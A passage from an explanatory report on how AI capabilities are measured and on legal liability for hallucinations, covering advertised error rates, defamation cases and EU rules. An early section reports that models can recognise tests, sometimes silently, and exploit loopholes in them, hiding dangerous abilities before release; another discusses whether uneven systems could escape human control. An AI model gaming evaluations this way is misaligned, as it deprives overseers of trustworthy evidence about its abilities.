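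Regulators can't determine from any of this what score should trigger a rule. The International Network explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results. Its guide also excludes tests of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, the subject of many of the companies' thresholds.

### Tests and real use in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, treats uneven ability as a normal feature of current systems. Bengio and colleagues write that leading systems can produce code and answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count objects in an image, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors in long tasks. The report, published in February 2026, covers evidence from before December 2025, so its examples describe older models. However, Humanity's First Exam found similar weaknesses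 in November.

Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", where tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. They think the tests often overstate how useful a model will be, because real tasks are more complicated. METR's study of code that passed tests but wasn't good enough to merge is a clear example.

Tests can also understate risk. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The International Network adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so evaluators can't rule this out by reading what the model writes. A regulator can't correct for the evaluation gap by taking a fixed number of points off every score, because the same model's programming score might overstate how useful it is while its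 cyberattack score understates how dangerous it is.

### Do visible errors show that the dangers are exaggerated?

People draw opposite policy conclusions from AI systems' mix of brilliant results and simple mistakes. Some conclude that the warnings must be exaggerated, because a system that can't count coffee mugs is unlikely to bring down a power grid.

There is a reasonable argument for this. Serious harm usually takes many steps, and a system that makes basic errors will probably get one of them wrong. Confident falsehoods also make a model less useful to someone trying to cause harm. A novice who follows invented laboratory instructions may waste months, and the five-step example shows that an error nobody can detect is an obstacle.

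But the argument works only if the visible errors affect the skills needed to cause the harm. Counting mugs in a photograph has little to do with finding a flaw in software. Bengio and colleagues list counting objects among the weaknesses of leading systems, but they also report a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. An attacker can use a model for the tasks it does well and do the rest alone. Most everyday errors are also failures of consistency, which matter less to someone who needs to succeed only once.

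Morris and colleagues make the argument more carefully. They suggest that a very uneven system may be a specialist that can't carry out complex plans across several fields on its own. It would need people to fill the gaps, and those people could notice what it was doing. Such a system would arguably be less likely to escape human control than one with similar ability in every field.

That is plausible, but Morris and colleagues present it as a hypothesis and call for research to test it. The hypothesis also concerns only the risk that a system acts alone. If the person filling the gaps is a criminal, human involvement offers no protection. They also describe an opposite danger, the "Golem Problem", in which a system with superhuman skill in a narrow field lacks the common sense to use it safely. Such a system might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences.

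A measure of unevenness would not be enough to identify the safer systems either. In the jaggedness index, a model that is one standard deviation below people on one task and one above them on another scores 1. A model that is one above on the first task and three above on the second gets the same score. The second model is better than the average person at both tasks, so it has no obvious gap for a person to fill. A model's ability to act alone depends on whether it is weak at something the plan requires, and how weak.

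Weaknesses can also disappear with the next release, or when a developer gives the model a tool that makes up for them. Morris and colleagues therefore recommend watching a model's floor as well as its spikes. They think a rising floor makes dangerous spikes more likely, because a complex attack combines reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge. But they also think spikes in certain fields could transform society long before the floor reaches human level, so a low floor offers only limited reassurance.

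### Does poor measurement call for more caution?

The other conclusion is that if nobody can measure these systems properly, governments and companies should be more careful with them. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out a danger reasoned this way.

This argument is stronger than the first, but it doesn't apply equally to every model. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true ability of 70 points, and testers know only its measured score. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, the chance that the model's true ability has reached 70 depends on how precise the test is.

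| Measured score | Typical error of 5 points | Typical error of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 31% |
| 80 | 98% | 69% |

A poor test makes the model that scored 60 much more worrying and the model that scored 80 less worrying, although a 69% chance of danger would still justify strong precautions. Poor measurement is therefore mainly a reason for caution about models that appear safe. If a possible disaster would do far more harm than the precautions, even the 2% chance might be too high.

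The argument is even stronger if tests tend to understate dangerous abilities. Testers usually have less time and fewer attempts than a determined attacker, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. But some tests overstate the danger, for example when a model answers written questions about viruses well but its user has no laboratory skills. Evaluators need to find out in which direction a test is likely to be wrong before they adjust its results.

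Precautions have drawbacks too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Poor measurement makes both mistakes more likely, so it supports steps that are easy to reverse, such as a limited release or a delay for further tests, more than it supports a permanent ban.

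The claim that capabilities are poorly measured is also too broad to guide a decision, because different risks need different tests. Doubts about chatbots that advise patients mostly concern how people use them, and a trial with real users could address those. Such a trial would not help a company judge whether its model can assist with a cyberattack. The company would need skilled testers, many attempts and a model with its safeguards turned off, so that testers don't mistake a refusal for an inability.

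## Rules on accuracy and liability for false statements

A company can advertise that its model solves expert problems and warn on the same page that the model makes mistakes. The law doesn't treat these two statements as contradictory in themselves. How much the warning protects the company depends on whether the company advertised a specific figure, what people use the model for, and whether a particular false statement harmed someone.

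### Advertised error rates

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, who enforces the state's consumer protection law, alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. He announced a settlement on 18 September 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024).

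The figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts summaries or individual statements. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate counts summaries, fewer than 54 of them contained a severe hallucination. If it counts statements, and each summary contains 20, the same rate allows more than a thousand severe errors.

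Such a low rate is also hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000, someone would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen items and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. An automated checker would be faster, but its own error rate would have to be extremely low.

State AG Report notes that the settlement requires Pieces to disclose any known risk of error in its marketing and explain what its metrics mean and how it calculates them. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company can have an outside auditor substantiate a metric instead of explaining it. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it had done nothing wrong and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. No court ruled on the dispute, so the case shows what a regulator expects of a published rate but not how often the software hallucinated.

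Workado sold a program that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as "98 percent" accurate. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found the program 53% accurate on general-purpose content, where tossing a coin would average 50%.

According to the FTC, the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. The 98% figure might therefore have been fair for student essays, but Workado claimed that accuracy for every kind of text from programs such as ChatGPT (Federal Register, 2025). The FTC charged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. On the second ground, a company can break the law even if its figure later turns out to be correct.

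The final order followed on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence", which the company must keep.

A general warning that AI makes mistakes would probably not have helped either company much. A hospital that reads "less than 1 in 100,000" will expect mistakes, but only about that many.

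### Legal research tools in 2024

Companies have also promised that their legal research tools avoid or eliminate hallucinations. Varun Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, tested leading tools sold with such promises. These tools search a database of legal documents before they answer, which should make them less likely to invent a case, but they still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

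Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. One company had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which could mean merely that every link leads to a real case. A tool that meets this standard can still misdescribe the case, so the promise and the study's result could both be accurate. A lawyer would probably have understood the promise more broadly.

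The researchers ran these tests in 2024 and published the study in a journal in 2025. The first version left out Westlaw's research tool because the team had no access to it. When they added it, it had the highest hallucination rate of the specialised tools. The results shouldn't be used to judge current products, which run on newer models.

### The duty of accuracy for high-risk systems

European law also imposes a duty of accuracy that applies regardless of what a company advertises. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help to decide who receives public benefits. These systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. A general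 chatbot is not high-risk merely because it answers questions, so Article 15 doesn't cover most of the falsehoods people complain about.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The EU moved to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Regulators have therefore had little chance to show what they consider appropriate.

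Article 15 sets no minimum score, which is sensible because a tolerable error rate for sorting post would be far too high for diagnosing cancer. But declared accuracy depends heavily on the choice of metric. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 50 of them are suitable. A program that rejects everyone is 95% accurate. It is also perfectly consistent because it always gives the same answer. To interpret the declared accuracy, a regulator would need to know how many suitable applicants the program rejects, which in this case is all 50.

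### False statements about people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase any that is wrong. The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed complaints against OpenAI under this rule. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it couldn't correct the date. In March 2025 it complained on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had described as a convicted murderer of two of his children. The invented story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

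noyb argued that a disclaimer can't replace the duty to be accurate. The group has a good point about the Norwegian case, since a small notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes does little for someone whose neighbours read that he is a murderer. But these are complaints, and a complaint doesn't settle what the law requires.

The duty to correct data is also harder to apply to a model than to a database. A chatbot gave three different wrong dates when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, so there may have been no single false record to correct. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not itself store personal data, though people may still have rights over the output of a chatbot built on it. The claim about storage seems too sweeping, because models can reproduce some facts about people very reliably. It fits invented facts better, since the company may have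 nothing to erase and can only stop the chatbot from repeating them.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes the exchange. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost on 19 May 2025. *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) described the case as apparently the first to allege that a chatbot had defamed someone.

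One of Judge Tracie Cason's three independent reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favor was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it sometimes gives inaccurate information. Riehl also admitted that he hadn't believed the accusation, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) treats as central to the result.

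Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. As a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that he could not meet this standard. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT makes errors, but that is different from knowing that a particular sentence about Walters was false. The third reason his claim failed was that he had no damages to recover.

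The warnings mattered in this case partly because the only person who read the accusation had seen them and didn't believe it. The company would face a much harder case if an employer believed a similar falsehood about a private person and refused to hire them. It therefore goes too far to conclude, as is sometimes done, that a disclaimer protects an AI company from defamation claims.

### The Munich ruling

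A year later, a German court gave much less weight to warnings and checking. The case concerned Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model and shown alongside Google's search results. In January 2026, someone searched for the German publisher Verlagshaus24 together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. A second search six days later produced a similar answer.

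The overviews had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source they cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The publisher's lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February and then through Google's online form. On 10 February a search still gave a similar answer.

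On 28 May the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), granted a preliminary injunction barring Google from repeating most of the disputed claims in its AI overviews, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German courts had long treated search engines as intermediaries, which normally had to act only after someone told them of an obvious violation. The court held that this protection did not cover the overviews because they were Google's own statements. Google's system had written them in its own words and under its own headings, and they contained accusations that appeared in none of the linked pages.

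The court also considered what would happen to the victims if Google were not responsible. The publisher couldn't sue the linked websites, because they had never made the accusations. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false claim that took some research to disprove.

Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a speaker normally remains liable for a statement even if the audience could disprove it. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. The overview was a complete statement with no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that if users had to check every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

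That last argument is awkward for any company that promotes a model's answers and also warns people not to rely on them. An unreliable tool can still save time when checking is quick, as programmers find when they test a model's code, so the argument isn't conclusive. But checking whether a publisher runs scams can take longer than the original search, and few people will bother.

The ruling is narrower than some accounts suggest. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system produces. But the court left open whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only when someone complains, since the publisher had complained and Google still hadn't compared the overview with its sources. Google also won on two of the disputed statements. The court did not consider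 one of them, a claim that the publisher worked with a debt collection agency, damaging enough to make Google prove it.

German courts haven't settled the matter either. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a Berlin decision of 1 June 2026 that rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results. The Berlin court thought users understood such texts as summaries of other people's websites. In 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false overview, but dismissed the case because the overview wasn't false. So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal the Munich decision. The company has also repeated its argument that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are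 Google's own words* (2026).

The outcomes differed partly because Walters sued for damages and had to prove fault, while the Munich publisher asked a court to stop the statements, which German law allows without proof of fault. The readers differed too, since Riehl disbelieved what he read, whereas the Munich court had to consider everyone who might search for the publisher. Even so, the courts disagree about whether a reader's knowledge that AI makes mistakes weakens a claim, which matters to every AI company. That argument helped defeat the claim in Georgia but failed in Munich.

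The Munich court could not use the EU's newer rules because the GDPR protects people, not companies, and the court read the AI Act as allowing a victim only to complain to a regulator.

### Product liability

The EU has also revised its product liability rules. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss. It doesn't cover harm to reputation, so it would not have helped Walters or the publisher.

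Under these rules, a warning alone can't make a defective product safe. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and advertising can raise that standard. But information is not a product under the directive, and it is unclear how courts will apply this to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. They could treat the advice as information, like a passage in a book, or as evidence that the software is defective. The second view seems more natural for a program sold to give medical advice than for a general chatbot.

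### Invented citations and the user's duty to check

Courts have been much less hesitant to hold users responsible. Lawyers have had ample warning since *Mata v. Avianca* that chatbots invent cases, and judges hold them answerable for what they file. Damien Charlotin, a researcher profiled in Robert (2026), keeps a public database of decisions in which someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026).

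The list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It grew by about three cases a day over that period and by about five a day from then until October 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in late October.

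These totals don't show that models invent cases more often than they used to. More people may be using AI to write legal documents, and opponents and judges may have become better at spotting fakes. Charlotin also notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without a mistake, so the count can't be turned into an error rate.

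AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the people caught filing such briefs mostly used chatbots. This is weak evidence in favour of specialised legal tools, because far more people use chatbots.

In a recent Massachusetts insurance case, a federal judge found that a California lawyer had relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings in three filings. The judge barred him from representing his clients in the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

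It is reasonable to expect lawyers to check what an AI system tells them, since they can look up a case in a legal database in minutes. The same duty would be much harsher on a patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom. In the Oxford study of medical advice, participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the models' correct suggestions.

### Which measures fit which duties

The published tests fit some of these legal duties much better than others.

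| Duty | Published measure that could help | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Have evidence for advertised accuracy | An independent test on the advertised kind of material, as in the Workado case | Outside tests of most companies' own hallucination rates |
| Make high-risk systems accurate and consistent | Accuracy over repeated and reworded tasks, as in the study of agents by Rabanser and colleagues | Agreed minimum levels for uses such as recruitment |
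| Keep personal data accurate | None that fits | The rate of false claims about private people, before and after a correction |
| Check a disputed AI summary against its sources | Vectara's test of summaries, and HalluHard's check of cited sources | Rates for the overviews that people see when they search |
| Compensate people for injuries | None that fits | The rate of harmful errors in ordinary use |
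| Verify citations before filing them | None needed, since the user can look up each case | The share of false citations that users catch |

AA-Omniscience, the source of many published hallucination rates, doesn't fit any row well. It could support a company's claim that its model declines to guess at hard factual questions. It would be poor evidence for a claim about summaries of patients' records, where the model's input contains the facts.

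The standard of proof is unsettled even for advertising, where regulators have done the most. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring expected that "competent and reliable evidence" for AI would probably have to include information about how a company trained and tested its model.

In defamation, a model's average accuracy doesn't determine whether a particular statement was false. A person whom the model falsely calls a murderer can be harmed even if it is right about 99.9% of people. Where the law requires proof of fault, a low error rate could still help a company show that it took reasonable care.

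The missing test for personal data would not be hard to design. Testers could ask a chatbot about a sample of consenting people, in several wordings and on several days, and count the false claims. They could then report the errors to the company and ask the same questions again. The second round matters most because it would show whether a correction had worked or the chatbot had merely stopped making the claim in response to one wording of the question.
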